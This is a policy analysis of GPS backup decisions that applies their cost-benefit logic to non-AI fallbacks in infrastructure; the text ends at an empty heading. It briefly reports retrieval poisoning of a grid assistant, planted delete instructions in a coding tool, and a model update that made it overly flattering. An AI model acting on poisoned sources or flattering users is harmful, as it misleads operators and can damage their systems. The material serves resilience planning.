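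The White House office that reviews regulations received the FCC's draft of a proposed rule on March 2, 2026 (Chemical Facility Security News, *FCC Sends PNT Solutions NPRM to OMB*, 2026). An attorney for the security industry expected the FCC to publish it that summer. But on September 4 the Wireless Infrastructure Association was still asking the commission to "expeditiously issue" a proposal (Jacobson, *Wireless Infrastructure Association Signals Support of GPS Alternatives*, 2026). On October 2, Neenan described the proposal as still forthcoming, shortly after more than 100 companies and trade associations asked senior officials to help stop NextNav's plan (*Dozens of Groups Urge Top Trump Officials to Oppose NextNav Plan*, 2026).

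In November, the International Association of Fire Chiefs withdrew its opposition to NextNav's plan and asked the FCC to continue testing and engineering review, according to Keith. Even after publishing a proposal, the FCC would have to collect comments and vote on a final rule before NextNav could build on the new frequencies. House members who write the spending bills have tried to block any work on the plan, though the full House had not taken up their bill when longform.social reported on it in the spring.

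None of the five witnesses at the House hearing of June 4, 2026 came from an eLoran company, which showed how far eLoran had dropped out of this debate. They represented the GPS industry, a planned timing and positioning service that would use television transmitters, NextNav, consumer electronics companies and Public Knowledge. Feld (2026), speaking for Public Knowledge, pointed out that both NextNav and the broadcasters need the FCC to change its rules before their systems are viable. In their petition, the broadcasters ask the FCC to require television stations to move to a new transmission format. Dyer, for the GPS industry, replied in effect that the market had already solved much of the problem, because commercial alternatives were serving American users.

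### The Pentagon's ground-based GPS

The remark about "ground-based GPS" came out of FORTRESS America, a program that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on September 30, 2026 to keep the armed forces working when civilian infrastructure fails. A Pentagon memorandum of October 6 listed better PNT resilience among the program's aims. Dale Marks, the assistant secretary in charge of military installations, made the remark to the news site Breaking Defense later that month and tied it to "primary operational platforms". RNTF's *US DOD's Fortress America Program* (2026) quotes him.

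Marks's phrase could mean eLoran, but it could just as easily mean short-range transmitters around a base, which would not help a phone network in the next state. In a December column for the magazine Inside GNSS, which RNTF reposted, Goward asked whether civilians would be able to use the system and had no answer. He argued that they should, because civilian demand is what made GPS receivers cheap. The Space Force has meanwhile contracted with OneWeb, a satellite company, for PNT from low orbit, according to RNTF's *Space Force OneWeb Contract Adds GPS Backup* (2026). Unlike the system Marks mentioned, the contract is a firm commitment, but it buys another signal from space.

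### Britain, South Korea and China

Britain added the loss of GPS in a severe solar storm to its national risk register in 2012. It is now building two backups, one that distributes time over optical fibre and one that uses eLoran. The eLoran plan adds four transmission sites to a timing signal that has been on air for decades. In a paper for the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, British officials wrote that existing funding covers full positioning and navigation for England, Wales and the Channel by 2030. Coverage of the North Sea, Ireland and Scotland would follow from 2032.

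France has committed to joining, which the officials thought might bring the dates forward. But according to Inside GNSS, Britain was still looking for the best sites and talking to possible suppliers in August 2026. Even if Britain keeps to its schedule, it will have taken 18 years to get from the risk register to a working service in the south.

South Korea has a more immediate reason. A South Korean politician counted 78 days of North Korean jamming in 2024 and 248 in 2025, according to RNTF's *GPS Backup* (2026), which reproduces part of a Tech Times article. A ship that loses its position near the maritime border could stray into northern waters, where the North might seize it. South Korea's network has only three transmitters and needs all of them.

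On December 1, 2026, the Oceans Ministry said it would add three more on the eastern and southern coasts. NK News, which reported the plan, gave no sites, schedule or budget. The foundation notes that earlier plans expanded and shrank.

China never shut down its Loran system, which still serves a vast area. Goward, an advocate, describes it as part of a coherent combination of signals from space and the ground, and the stations' continued operation is not in dispute. China therefore comes closest to what the United States might have had if it had left its own network running. Canada is only at the earliest stage, with a proposal for an eLoran service that appears in RNTF's *eLoran proposal in Canada, research in Europe* (2026).

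### Why nothing has replaced Loran

The Coast Guard's position in 2009 explains much of the decision to close Loran. It paid for the system out of its own budget, but its users had largely moved to GPS. Phone companies and other users of precise time had the most to gain from eLoran, and they contributed nothing. An agency in that position benefits from closing the system even if the country as a whole loses. The Senate bill to repay the Coast Guard from transport funds would have corrected part of this mismatch, but Congress dropped the bill's eLoran provisions.

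Federal policy still works in much the same way. Any agency that requires an addition to GPS has to fund it, as the FCC noted in its inquiry. *U.S. Space-Based Positioning, Navigation and Timing (PNT) Policy Update* (Martin, 2026) shows 13 departments and agencies in the structure that coordinates national policy. If each of them would benefit modestly from a backup, none has a good reason to pay for all of it.

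In 2018 Congress made the Secretary of Transportation responsible for a timing backup, but only if Congress funded it, so the lack of an owner can't fully explain why the United States has not replaced its GPS backup. Assigning responsibility without a budget made little difference. Eight years later the department has produced a roadmap and a set of tests.

Private users have a similar reason to hold back. The phone carriers' association praised eLoran in 2009, when the Coast Guard was paying for it, but ten years later wireless companies gave no clear sign that they would subscribe to a backup. They may have hoped somebody else would pay, or judged that their own clocks would outlast any likely outage. Either reason would explain their answer to the department, so that answer is weak evidence of how much the country needs a backup.

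Rival vendors and spectrum users have caused much of the recent delay, but they do not explain the shutdown. In 2006 the independent team saw no cost-effective competitor to eLoran, and eLoran did not need anyone else's frequencies. The fight over the 900-megahertz band is better seen as a result of the government's unwillingness to pay for a backup. A vendor that cannot rely on appropriations or subscriptions has to find income elsewhere, and NextNav sought it from spectrum. This gave railways, utilities and security companies something definite to lose, while the many more people who would benefit from a backup have little reason to write to the FCC.

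The remaining possibility is that the government was right that the need was too weak to justify the expense, and some of the evidence supports this. In 2009 the House worried mainly that the GPS constellation would shrink, but it had 32 satellites in April 2026. Transportation users had other navigation aids. South Korea, the country with the most urgent program, suffers jamming on a scale that the United States has not experienced at home. Martin also cautions in the slides that combining GPS with a bad alternative "makes things worse".

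But this explanation credits officials with a judgment they did not make. DHS certified that it could do without Loran while it was still studying whether the country needed a timing backup. Given what officials knew in 2009, closing Loran-C as a navigation aid was defensible, but it was premature to close the basis for a timing backup, especially with 19 of 24 stations already converted. Congress has since declared in law that a timing backup is needed, and has neither repealed that declaration nor funded a backup. Britain, which does not face South Korea's daily interference, assessed the risk and then allocated money. The closest the United States has come to a reasoned refusal is a RAND Corporation economic study that found the cost of a national backup hard to justify, and it appeared a decade after the Loran shutdown.

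## Whether a backup is worth its cost

A backup for GPS is worth buying if it prevents more loss than it costs. Engineers can estimate the cost of towers, clocks and staff fairly well. The loss is harder to estimate, because the United States has not had to do without GPS since coming to depend on it. Economists have relied on interviews and models, and they disagree mainly about how long an outage would last and how well people would cope.

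### Estimates of the damage

*Economic Benefits of the Global Positioning System (GPS)* (O'Connor, Gallaher et al., 2019) estimated that a 30-day GPS outage would cost the US private sector about $30 billion, or $1 billion a day. RTI International, a research institute, did the study for NIST and consulted nearly 200 experts. The method varied by industry. For delivery and service fleets, the researchers took one month of the labour, fuel and repair savings from GPS, then subtracted a little because drivers would keep some fuel-saving habits.

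One study estimated that a 30-day GPS outage would cause losses of $16 billion to $35 billion, and it advised readers to treat the total as a rough order of magnitude. The Department of Commerce chose the 30-day length, and nobody knows whether a solar storm or an attack could stop GPS for that long. The study also assumed that other countries' navigation satellites would fail at the same time.

Two sectors account for two-thirds of the $30 billion. The maritime sector (shipping, ports and boating) would lose $10.4 billion, and telecommunications would lose $9.8 billion. An outage during the spring planting season would add $15 billion, because many American farmers steer their machinery by GPS.

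The maritime loss is far larger than the past benefit of GPS to the same sector, which O'Connor and colleagues valued at almost nothing. GPS gained mariners little because they already had Loran and their own skills, but losing it after Loran had closed would cost them a great deal. Loran's closure explains only part of the difference, because about $6.7 billion of the loss would fall on ports, where automated container handling needs an accuracy that Loran never offered.

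Flytkjær and Sabri (2023), in *The economic impact on the UK of a disruption to GNSS*, estimated that losing satellite navigation would cost Britain £7.6 billion over seven days, or £1.4 billion over 24 hours. Emergency services, roads and shipping account for 88 percent of the seven-day loss. Emergency calls would take longer because operators could not see where callers were, and dispatchers would lose track of their ambulances. Traffic would slow, and automatic cranes in the ports would stop. Finance would lose nothing, because exchanges and traders have clocks that can keep good time for a week. The British government still uses a similar total of £7.4 billion for a week's disruption (Brammer 2026, *Prioritizing PNT*).

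The British and American daily totals look alike, but Britain's economy is only about a seventh the size of America's. Relative to the economy, the British estimate is roughly ten times as high. Much of the gap comes from emergency services. Flytkjær and Sabri expected them to lose about £500 million a day, whereas O'Connor and colleagues did not put a value on lives saved by emergency crews. The British team also assumed that older methods such as paper maps would do little to reduce losses, because people would have no time to return to them. That makes its total look high, though the assumption is reasonable for a control room that no longer keeps paper maps.

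### Why RAND advised against a backup

In *Analyzing a More Resilient National Positioning, Navigation, and Timing Capability*, a RAND study for DHS, Mason, Bonomo and colleagues (2021) started from particular threats instead of an outage of a chosen length. A severe solar storm was the only plausible event they found that would disrupt GPS across the whole economy. They expected one about once a century and modelled it as lasting three days. They thought jammers could affect only parts of cities, and that police would usually find the operators within days. Even an attack on several industries in Los Angeles and Long Beach would cost only $5 million to $13 million a day.

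They dismissed other threats as reasons to buy a backup. A receiver can detect spoofing by comparing GPS with other signals or, if it is on a phone mast, with its own known position. Hackers would have to disable Europe's Galileo satellites as well as GPS. They also found a limited war against navigation satellites implausible.

Mason and colleagues concluded that the losses from a GPS outage are "surprisingly low" once the estimates include adaptation and existing alternatives. Most car journeys follow routes the driver knows, stored maps would still work, and many firms already own good clocks. They therefore judged that government investment in a GPS backup "appears unwarranted at this time".

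RAND's figures fit this conclusion less well than the wording suggests. The summary puts nationwide losses in the tens to hundreds of millions of dollars a day, but the sector estimates in the cost-benefit chapter add up to between $785 million and $1.3 billion. This is close to RTI's total, partly because RAND adopted several of RTI's sector figures, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

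| | O’Connor and colleagues | Flytkjær and Sabri | Mason and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | United States | Britain | United States |
| Length of outage | 30 days | 7 days | 3 days |
| Total loss | $30 billion, or $45 billion in planting season | £7.6 billion | $2.4 billion to $4.0 billion |
| Average loss per day | $1 billion | £1.1 billion | $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion |
| Largest losses | Maritime, telecommunications | Emergency services, roads, maritime | Ports, road freight, farming in planting season |

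RAND's case against a backup depends much more on the outage being short and on any one system preventing little of the loss. Ports and farm machinery need accuracy of better than a metre, which eLoran cannot supply. Mason and colleagues estimated that a full eLoran service would prevent $432 million of losses over a three-day storm, or 11 to 18 percent of the total. Most of that would depend on eLoran receivers being bought by pleasure-boat owners, who have historically been careful about spending. A timing-only version would prevent $54 million, or about 1 to 2 percent.

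The timing figure includes no losses for phone networks because RAND concluded that 4G networks could run for weeks without GPS. It rejected RTI's estimate that they would lose $40 million on the first day and $456 million a day after a month. Even at RTI's first-day rate, three days of phone losses would add $120 million and more than triple the value of a timing backup. RAND also warned that the small transmitters in 5G networks might not work without GPS, depending on design choices that companies had yet to make, so its estimate of zero, though reasonable for 4G, may be too low for 5G.

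Equipping a few ports with their own positioning systems could be cheaper than building a national system. Los Angeles, Long Beach, Norfolk and New York would suffer 90 percent of the port losses, so protecting those four would prevent most of the damage.

Mason and colleagues called "time-proven, robust fallbacks" highly desirable and warned against policies that encourage operators to give them up. They also assumed in their estimates that no industry will discard its existing backups and rely on GPS alone. RAND's argument against buying a new national backup therefore depends on people keeping their old methods.

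Operators may not keep backups, although Mason and colleagues expected firms with a lot at stake to protect themselves. London Economics' *Resilient Time Dissemination* found signs of a market failure in Britain, where the direct gains from buying resilient timing were smaller than the wider damage from an outage. A phone company, for example, counts its own lost revenue but not the losses of businesses whose calls fail.

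### The dispute over a timing backup

Supporters of a backup responded in GPS World's *RAND* (2021), written by the president of the Resilient Navigation and Timing Foundation. Pat Diamond, who runs a network company and sat on a government advisory board, complained that RAND "hides its more important findings". He meant four federal measures that the study describes as "cost-effective or close to cost-effective". One is a national backup for timing alone, using fibre, eLoran or low-orbit satellites.

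Diamond's point about emphasis was reasonable, since Congress was then considering whether to fund the timing backup it had ordered. But the study's calculations only weakly support that backup. Mason and colleagues estimated that nationwide outages would have to average about one day a year for even a cheap timing system to pay for itself, which is hard to reconcile with "close to cost-effective". The critics would have had a stronger case against the assumption that phone networks lose nothing.

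Greg Winfree, a former Transportation official, argued that small changes to the inputs can transform the result of such a study. He also thought a backup would make GPS a less attractive target. If so, it would reduce the chance of an attack as well as the damage from one, a benefit that is easy to leave out of a cost comparison. An unnamed retired DHS official suspected the release was timed to derail the funding but could not suggest a motive.

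Other specialists agreed with RAND. In Breaking Defense's *USG Should Beware Exaggerated Threat To GPS*, Brian Weeden of the Secure World Foundation, which studies space policy, said the risks were real but some scenarios had overstated them. The GPS industry's trade association largely agreed, and said money for alternatives should not come out of the GPS program. The Department of Transportation was more worried about spoofing than RAND was. In Inside GNSS's *PNT*, a department official said it considered authenticated signals and tougher receivers important.

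### Interference since 2022

According to the retired DHS official, RAND finished the study in 2019. At that time, Mason and colleagues noted a "complete absence" of deliberate attempts to jam GPS across an American city. They calculated that it would take more than a hundred such attacks in a decade to justify even the cheaper backups.

In 2022, interference disrupted GPS around the Denver and Dallas–Fort Worth airports. London Economics' *Flying blind* (2024) compared flight records from the disruptions with the previous week and with annual averages, and found no significant rise in delays, diversions or cancellations. This supports RAND's view that users with other equipment can cope. Aviation is an easy test of that view, though, because regulators require airlines and airports to plan for equipment failures. Flytkjær and Sabri had expected little loss in aviation and far more on roads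 and in ports.

The persistent jamming of South Korea challenges RAND's assumptions more seriously. Police can track down a jammer in Los Angeles but have no authority across a hostile border, so interference by a foreign state can last much longer than RAND expected. The mainland United States has no such neighbour, so these incidents do not by themselves raise the expected loss there close to the RTI total. They do weaken the claim that almost every disruption ends within days.

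### The break-even calculation

A simple formula gives a backup's average yearly benefit:

yearly probability of an outage × days it lasts × cost per day × share of the loss the backup prevents

The backup breaks even when this equals its yearly cost. As an illustration, take a cost of $36 million a year, which is what the 2009 budget expected to save in the first year by closing Loran. A 30-day outage at $1 billion a day would cost $30 billion. If the backup prevented all of that, it would break even at a yearly probability of 0.12 percent:

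$36 million ÷ $30 billion = 0.0012

If the backup prevented only a tenth of the loss, the probability would have to be ten times higher, at 1.2 percent. The table also includes RAND's estimates for a three-day storm at the same yearly cost.

| Assumption | Loss prevented per outage | Break-even probability per year | Equivalent to one outage every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days, backup prevents all the loss | $30 billion | 0.12% | 830 years |
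| 30 days, backup prevents a tenth | $3 billion | 1.2% | 83 years |
| 3-day storm, full eLoran | $432 million | 8.3% | 12 years |
| 3-day storm, eLoran for timing only | $54 million | 67% | 18 months |

Mason and colleagues put the chance of a severe storm at about 1 percent a year. At that rate, a backup that prevented a tenth of the losses from a 30-day outage would save an average of $30 million a year, nearly as much as it costs. In a three-day storm, full eLoran would save only about $4 million a year on the same basis. Supporters and opponents therefore disagree largely about whether a long outage is possible.

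The $36 million is also too low for a real project because it covers running an old network but leaves out new stations and user equipment. RAND noted that specialized receivers can cost thousands of dollars each. At $1,000 each, receivers for 100,000 users would cost $100 million, nearly three times the assumed annual running cost.

A British backup would be cheaper. *$1.32B/day Damage w/o GNSS* (RNT Foundation, 2017) cites a London Economics estimate that three eLoran masts would cost about £50 million over 15 years, or £3.3 million a year. If the masts prevented a tenth of the £7.6 billion loss from a week-long outage, they would break even at a 0.44 percent annual chance of such an outage. Even if the loss estimate were ten times too high, they would break even with one such outage every 23 years.

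The probability is the least certain input. Mason and colleagues wrote that the data do not allow defensible estimates. According to the National Audit Office, the British government in 2025 put the chance of severe space weather within five years at 5 to 25 percent, or about 1 to 6 percent a year. But such a storm would not necessarily stop satellite navigation for a week. The RNT Foundation complained in *PNT loss on UK National Risk Register* (2023) that the register treated the loss of positioning, navigation and timing as vanishingly unlikely.

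The formula also gives a 1 percent chance of losing $30 billion the same weight as a certain loss of $300 million. A government may reasonably pay more to avoid the rare disaster, just as households pay more for fire insurance than they expect to claim. The Cabinet Office's *Loss of Positioning, Navigation and Timing (PNT) services* warns of "catastrophic and cascading effects", which adding up losses by sector may not capture.

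### Applying the formula to AI

A hospital or utility can use the same formula to decide whether to keep a non-AI fallback, but it will know less about some of the inputs.

| Input | GPS backup | Non-AI fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost | Fairly well known for stations, less so for receivers | The operator can price staff, training and equipment |
| Probability | No system-wide outage in 31 years, but a guess for rare events | A guess for serious faults, because suppliers often replace their models |
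| Days | About three for a solar storm, a guess for an attack | Suppliers' records cover brief outages, but withdrawing a flawed model could take much longer |
| Cost per day | Estimates for each sector, with large disagreements | The operator can estimate its own loss, but the national loss is a guess |
| Share prevented | 1 to 18 percent for eLoran in RAND's storm | A guess until staff try working without the AI |

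Suppose a payment company uses AI to decide which transfers to block. All the figures here are invented. If the AI fails and the company has no other way to check transfers, it has to stop them all and loses $4 million a day. For $1 million a year, it could keep a set of fixed rules and a team of reviewers able to handle half the volume. In a two-day outage, they would prevent this much loss:

2 days × $4 million × 0.5 = $4 million

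The fallback breaks even if such an outage happens once every four years.

Growing dependence does not always make that fallback more valuable. If the company's business tripled, a two-day outage would put $24 million at risk instead of $8 million. But a team of the same size could handle only a sixth of the transfers, so it would still prevent $4 million in losses and leave $20 million unprotected. The company would have to enlarge the team to prevent more.

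A backup becomes more valuable as a company loses its ability to adapt. At first, the company may still employ people who used to check transfers by hand. If they could handle half the volume, a separate team would add little, and a manager using the formula would sensibly decline to pay for one. Once those people had left, the separate team would be worth $4 million per outage, but the company would have to recruit and train it from scratch. Calculating the benefit one year at a time can therefore lead a company to let a cheap fallback disappear and later pay for an expensive one. A fairer calculation would cover several years and include the cost of rebuilding.

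Flytkjær and Sabri valued the tracking of Britain's emergency vehicles and crews at £110 million a year, but estimated that losing it for one week would cost almost £2 billion. The loss is so much larger because dispatchers have come to rely on satellite navigation, while the yearly benefit is measured against a country that never adopted it and where dispatchers would have kept other tools. An AI tool that saves a hospital little money each year could likewise be very expensive to lose, so its annual savings are a poor guide to how much protection it needs.

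The harm would be greater still if one fault hit many organizations at once. Suppose ten hospitals each see 100 emergency patients a day and have room for 10 more. If an AI fault closes one emergency department, the other nine can take 90 of its patients, and 10 go without care. If the same fault closes all ten, 1,000 patients go without care, which is a hundred times as many from ten times as many closures. No single hospital's accounts would show this added harm, which leaves open who should pay for the extra protection.

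These arguments, like RAND's reasoning about GPS, favour keeping a fallback where staff and procedures still exist, even if building one from nothing would not be worth the cost. They do not show that every AI-dependent service needs a fallback. A company that loses little during brief outages might do better to wait until its AI is working again.

### Spending the money on reliability instead

A fallback helps only when the AI fails, but making the AI more reliable prevents some failures. The AI's supplier can also spread the cost of that improvement over all its customers. If 1,000 customers shared a $100 million improvement equally, each would pay $100,000, a tenth of what the payment company would spend on its fallback every year.

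Suppose the payment company, before its growth, faces a 25 percent yearly chance of the two-day outage. Its expected loss is $2 million a year, and the fallback would save half of that, which equals the fallback's yearly cost of $1 million. If spending that $1 million on reliability instead could cut the chance of an outage to 10 percent, it would save $1.2 million a year. The remaining expected loss would be $800,000, so adding the fallback would save only $400,000 a year, less than it costs. On these figures, the company should buy reliability and do without the fallback.

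This argument is strong for faults that are common, because the supplier can count them and see whether they become rarer. It is weaker for rare faults. If a supplier promises to cut the chance of a serious fault from 1 percent a year to half a percent, customers would need centuries of records to check, and they would probably be using a different model long before then. But customers can test a fallback in an afternoon by switching off the AI and measuring how much work gets done.

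Greater reliability can also increase dependence. When a system is as reliable as GPS has been, backup equipment looks like a waste of money. Staff get regular practice in working without an AI system if it fails every month. A system that fails every ten years may be much better on ordinary days but leave a hospital with nobody who has done the job by hand. Analysts will therefore overestimate the savings from reliability if they assume that each outage will cost the same as before.

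## How infrastructure depends on AI and how that AI can fail

If an AI system that advises hospital doctors stops working, the doctors can still treat patients, but if one that controls the switches on a power grid stops working, engineers may have only seconds to take over. The value of a fallback therefore depends on what the AI does for the service and on how the service loses the AI.

### Three levels of dependence

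At the lowest level, AI summarizes records, forecasts demand or flags a suspicious payment, and a person decides what to do. At the middle level, it prepares an action, such as rerouting power around a damaged line, and carries it out once a person approves. At the highest level, it acts without waiting for approval, though a person may be monitoring it.

In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) suggest what kind of oversight suits different infrastructure tasks. They accept full automation for balancing electrical loads within milliseconds, because people are too slow. For predictive maintenance, which forecasts when equipment will need repair, they want a supervisor who can interrupt the AI. They would require a person's approval before AI restores or reconfigures a service after a breakdown. These are recommendations, so they are not evidence of how many operators work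 this way.

The level of dependence on AI affects how much time staff have to respond when the AI stops. If the AI blocks fraudulent transfers on its own, a payment company has to react within seconds. If it only writes a weekly fraud report, the company may not miss it until the following week.

A service can give AI a lot of control without depending on it. A grid that lets AI balance its loads does not depend on AI if conventional controllers can take over and keep the power on, even if less efficiently. CISA calls power companies' use of GPS time "an effective model" because the companies benefit from it but can operate without it.

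Infrastructure can also come to depend on AI that only gives advice. Suppose a radiologist can read 50 scans a day unaided and 100 with AI that marks suspicious areas. A hospital with 1,000 scans a day needs 20 radiologists without the AI and 10 with it. Once the hospital employs only 10, losing the AI halves the number of scans it can read, even though a doctor makes every diagnosis.

### Where operators already use AI

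The best figures on AI use come from finance. In a survey published in November 2024 by the Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, about three-quarters of financial firms already used AI, and another tenth planned to start within three years (Shelby, 2026, *The AI Resilience Gap*). Most uses involved some automated decision-making, but firms described only a small fraction as fully autonomous. Shelby adds that AI is now entering credit decisions, transaction monitoring and trading.

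The survey is two years old, so current use is probably higher. It also measures use, not dependence, so a bank that uses AI to write advertisements counts the same as one that uses it to approve loans.

Sharma and Pursiainen list uses of AI in the other sectors but don't say how common they are. Drones and other robots inspect transmission towers, pipelines and offshore wind farms. Crawling and underwater robots examine water and sewage systems. Hospitals use delivery robots and robot-assisted surgery, and transport companies are introducing driverless vehicles and ships. Much of this work is inspection, where the AI may steer the robot by itself but only advises on repairs.

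A driverless taxi depends on AI by design, because it cannot carry passengers with its AI switched off. A city's transport system does not depend on such taxis as long as it has buses, trains and human drivers.

General-purpose AI is harder to track. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, write that infrastructure organizations are adopting it faster than they are learning to check it. They also describe "shadow AI", which employees use without approval or records, for example to diagnose a fault or write code. A manager could therefore not know that the organization depends on AI, much as many operators do not realize that their equipment relies on GPS.

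The evidence shows that AI is widely used in infrastructure, but dependence on it is still largely a forecast outside a few services such as driverless taxis. Thapa and colleagues use an imagined incident to explain the danger to power grids, and Shelby's account of a failing credit model is also hypothetical. The best-documented case of an organization having to remove an AI system it relied on comes from the US military.

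### One output and many tasks

GPS gives every user the same output, and anyone with a good enough clock or a surveyed location can measure its error. Even so, CISA could specify a common backup only for timing, because people who use GPS for positioning need such different levels of accuracy.

AI tasks do not share a unit of measurement. A forecast of electricity demand can be wrong by a number of megawatts, a system that ranks emergency patients can overlook a heart attack, and a fraud filter can block an honest customer. A substitute that does one of these tasks well is not necessarily qualified for another, so a team of fraud reviewers could not take over from AI that schedules trains.

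A general-purpose model can do all these tasks, but relying on one makes a non-AI fallback harder to arrange. Suppose a hospital, a water company and a transit agency each use the same model for 20 tasks. One fault could disrupt all 60. Another model might be able to take them all over, but replacing the AI with people and fixed rules could require 60 separate procedures. The three organizations would do better to start with fallbacks for the few tasks they need for their minimum acceptable output.

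### Six ways to lose an AI system

An operator can lose the use of its AI in six ways, only some of which resemble the ways people lose GPS.

| Loss of AI | Closest GPS counterpart | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Outage at the AI or cloud company | GPS outage, or jamming if an attacker causes it | Usually minutes or hours |
| Silent failure | GPS satellites broadcasting the wrong time | Until somebody notices and fixes it |
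| Manipulation by an attacker | Spoofing | Until somebody notices and removes the cause |
| Changed or retired model | None | Permanent unless the supplier reverses it |
| Withdrawal by a supplier or government | Deliberate degradation of GPS, but not for a single customer | Months or permanent |
| Operator switches off AI it distrusts | A ship's crew ignoring GPS during suspected spoofing | Until the operator trusts the AI again or replaces it |

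CISA planned for three kinds of GPS loss: local interference for a limited time, a nationwide failure lasting days, and a loss with no known end. For an indefinite loss, the country would need another signal, and receivers that can use it, already in place. Most AI outages are temporary. Retiring or withdrawing a model is closer to an indefinite loss, although customers may get some warning.

### Outages at AI and cloud companies

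Outages at AI suppliers are frequent but usually short. On November 23, 2026, requests to all the main Claude models from the American company Anthropic failed more often than usual for 1 hour and 18 minutes, according to *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026) by the tracking site IsAIDownNow. The site also recorded 23 minutes of errors in the two most capable Claude models on November 19 and 16 minutes in one of them on November 27.

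These incidents lasted just under two hours in total over nine days. None was a total outage, so software that retried failed requests may often have succeeded. The delay would hardly matter to a hospital that uses Claude to draft letters, but it could be serious for a service that needs an answer within seconds.

Cloud outages can last longer and affect many more companies. In October 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power, stopped the messaging app Signal and disrupted Slack, Zoom and thousands of websites. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* traces it to a failure in the internet's address system that cut off one of Amazon's databases. According to Converge Digest, the outage lasted a little over 15 hours and affected more than 75 AWS services, including SageMaker, which customers use to build and run machine-learning models.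 An operator running its own model on SageMaker could have lost access to it even though the model had no fault.

An attacker could cause a similar loss by flooding a supplier's servers with traffic or cutting the operator's internet connection. This would be much like jamming, because the AI would still exist but its answers would not reach the operator.

### Wrong answers without a warning

In a silent failure, the AI keeps answering on time and in the right format, but the answers get worse. Shelby gives the example of a lender that starts lending to a new group of customers. Its credit model scores every application promptly, and the monitoring equipment shows that the service is healthy, but the scores no longer fit the people applying. The same can happen if a supplier changes the model without the lender realizing.

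In September 2025, Anthropic reported that three infrastructure bugs had intermittently worsened Claude's answers since August. Claude remained available, and Anthropic's tests did not detect the decline that users were complaining about. The case shows that a silent failure can last for weeks, but not how much harm one would do in a hospital or control room, since the company reported poorer answers rather than accidents.

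Like AI, GPS can keep running while giving wrong output. On January 26, 2016, some GPS satellites broadcast a time correction that was wrong by about 13 microseconds, nearly nine times the error that 4G phone networks allow. An engineer with an independent clock could see that mistake immediately, but a lender may need months to discover that its AI has been approving the wrong loans.

A more ambiguous case is Amazon's online shop, which failed several times within days in March 2026. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), internal documents linked the failures to changes that engineers had made with generative AI, but the company publicly disputed that its AI tools were to blame. If the documents were right, switching off the AI would not have been enough to restore the shop, because engineers would also have had to find and undo the faulty changes.

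Attackers can deliberately cause an AI to give wrong answers. Thapa and colleagues describe a scenario in which a grid company uses an AI assistant that consults manuals and maintenance records. An attacker alters one of these sources, and the assistant recommends a dangerous switching action that looks like normal procedure. An engineer under time pressure accepts it. Although the AI only advises and a human makes the decision, this offers limited protection when the advice is plausible and there is little time to check it.

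In July 2025, Amazon released a version of its Q coding assistant containing an attacker's instructions to delete users' files and cloud resources. Amazon said the instructions failed to run because they contained an error, and it withdrew the version.

Manipulation resembles spoofing because the victim receives a false answer that looks genuine. But a corrupted software update can reach customers worldwide, while a spoofer's signal reaches only receivers within range of the transmitter.

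### Changed and retired models

The US government publishes the format of the civil GPS signal, and receivers can use the same signal for decades. AI companies replace their products much faster. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that made it flatter users excessively, then began reversing the update three days later. That August, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it introduced GPT-5, then restored it for paying customers within days because of complaints. Businesses that had connected their own software directly to GPT-4o kept their access, so the removal mainly affected people using ChatGPT.

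A new model can cause problems even if it is better overall. In *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that she worried about people trusting a replacement too much at first. Users learn which of a model's answers to double-check. After a change, they may keep checking for the old model's mistakes and miss the different ones the new model makes.

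The closure of Loran-C resembles this more closely than any GPS failure does, because the Coast Guard retired a working signal with about a month's notice.

### The removal of Claude from the Pentagon

In late 2024 Anthropic became the first AI company to gain approval for the Pentagon's classified networks. Claude was still the only AI model in use there on February 27, 2026, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026). Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on being free to use it for all lawful purposes.

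The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and planned to make its contractors certify that they did not use Claude. The military got six months to phase out Claude. Two sources told CBS News that the military was using Claude in its strikes on Iran at the time.

Two systems in particular needed a new model. One was Maven Smart System, run by Palantir, which the military uses to analyze intelligence and manage operations. The other was Claude Gov, which defense staff liked for its ease of use, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* reports. Claude summarized information in these networks and could not fire a weapon, so the Pentagon was at the lowest level of dependence.

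Within hours of the blacklisting, OpenAI announced a deal to supply a replacement for the classified networks. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping models was simple. The surrounding work was slow because engineers had to disconnect Claude from each piece of software, officials had to approve the replacement's security, and staff had to learn to use it.

On March 17, the Pentagon's AI chief said it would take more than a month just to start the transition away from Anthropic, according to *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the work had moved by September 10 and that Maven had switched months earlier, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). In early October, the BBC reported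 that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, in a story Prensa Libre carried as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). The removal took just over seven months, and *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (Qué!, 2026) reports that it finished more than a month past the deadline.

The Pentagon needed seven months to replace the AI while the old model was still running, so that figure does not measure how well the military could have worked without any AI. If Anthropic had cut off access on the day of the order, the classified networks would have lost their only AI model, and staff would have had to work without one until another was approved. Anthropic instead offered to help with a "smooth transition", according to Fortune's *pentagon officially defines anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

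A hospital would probably face fewer security checks than the Pentagon, but it would have fewer engineers and less influence over suppliers, and it might get less than six months' notice.

An AI company can close one customer's account without affecting its other customers. Nobody could withdraw GPS from a single hospital in this way, because a GPS receiver only picks up a broadcast signal and its owner needs no account or contract. The United States can weaken the service for everyone, and it deliberately reduced the accuracy of the civil signal until May 2000.

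### Switching off AI that the operator distrusts

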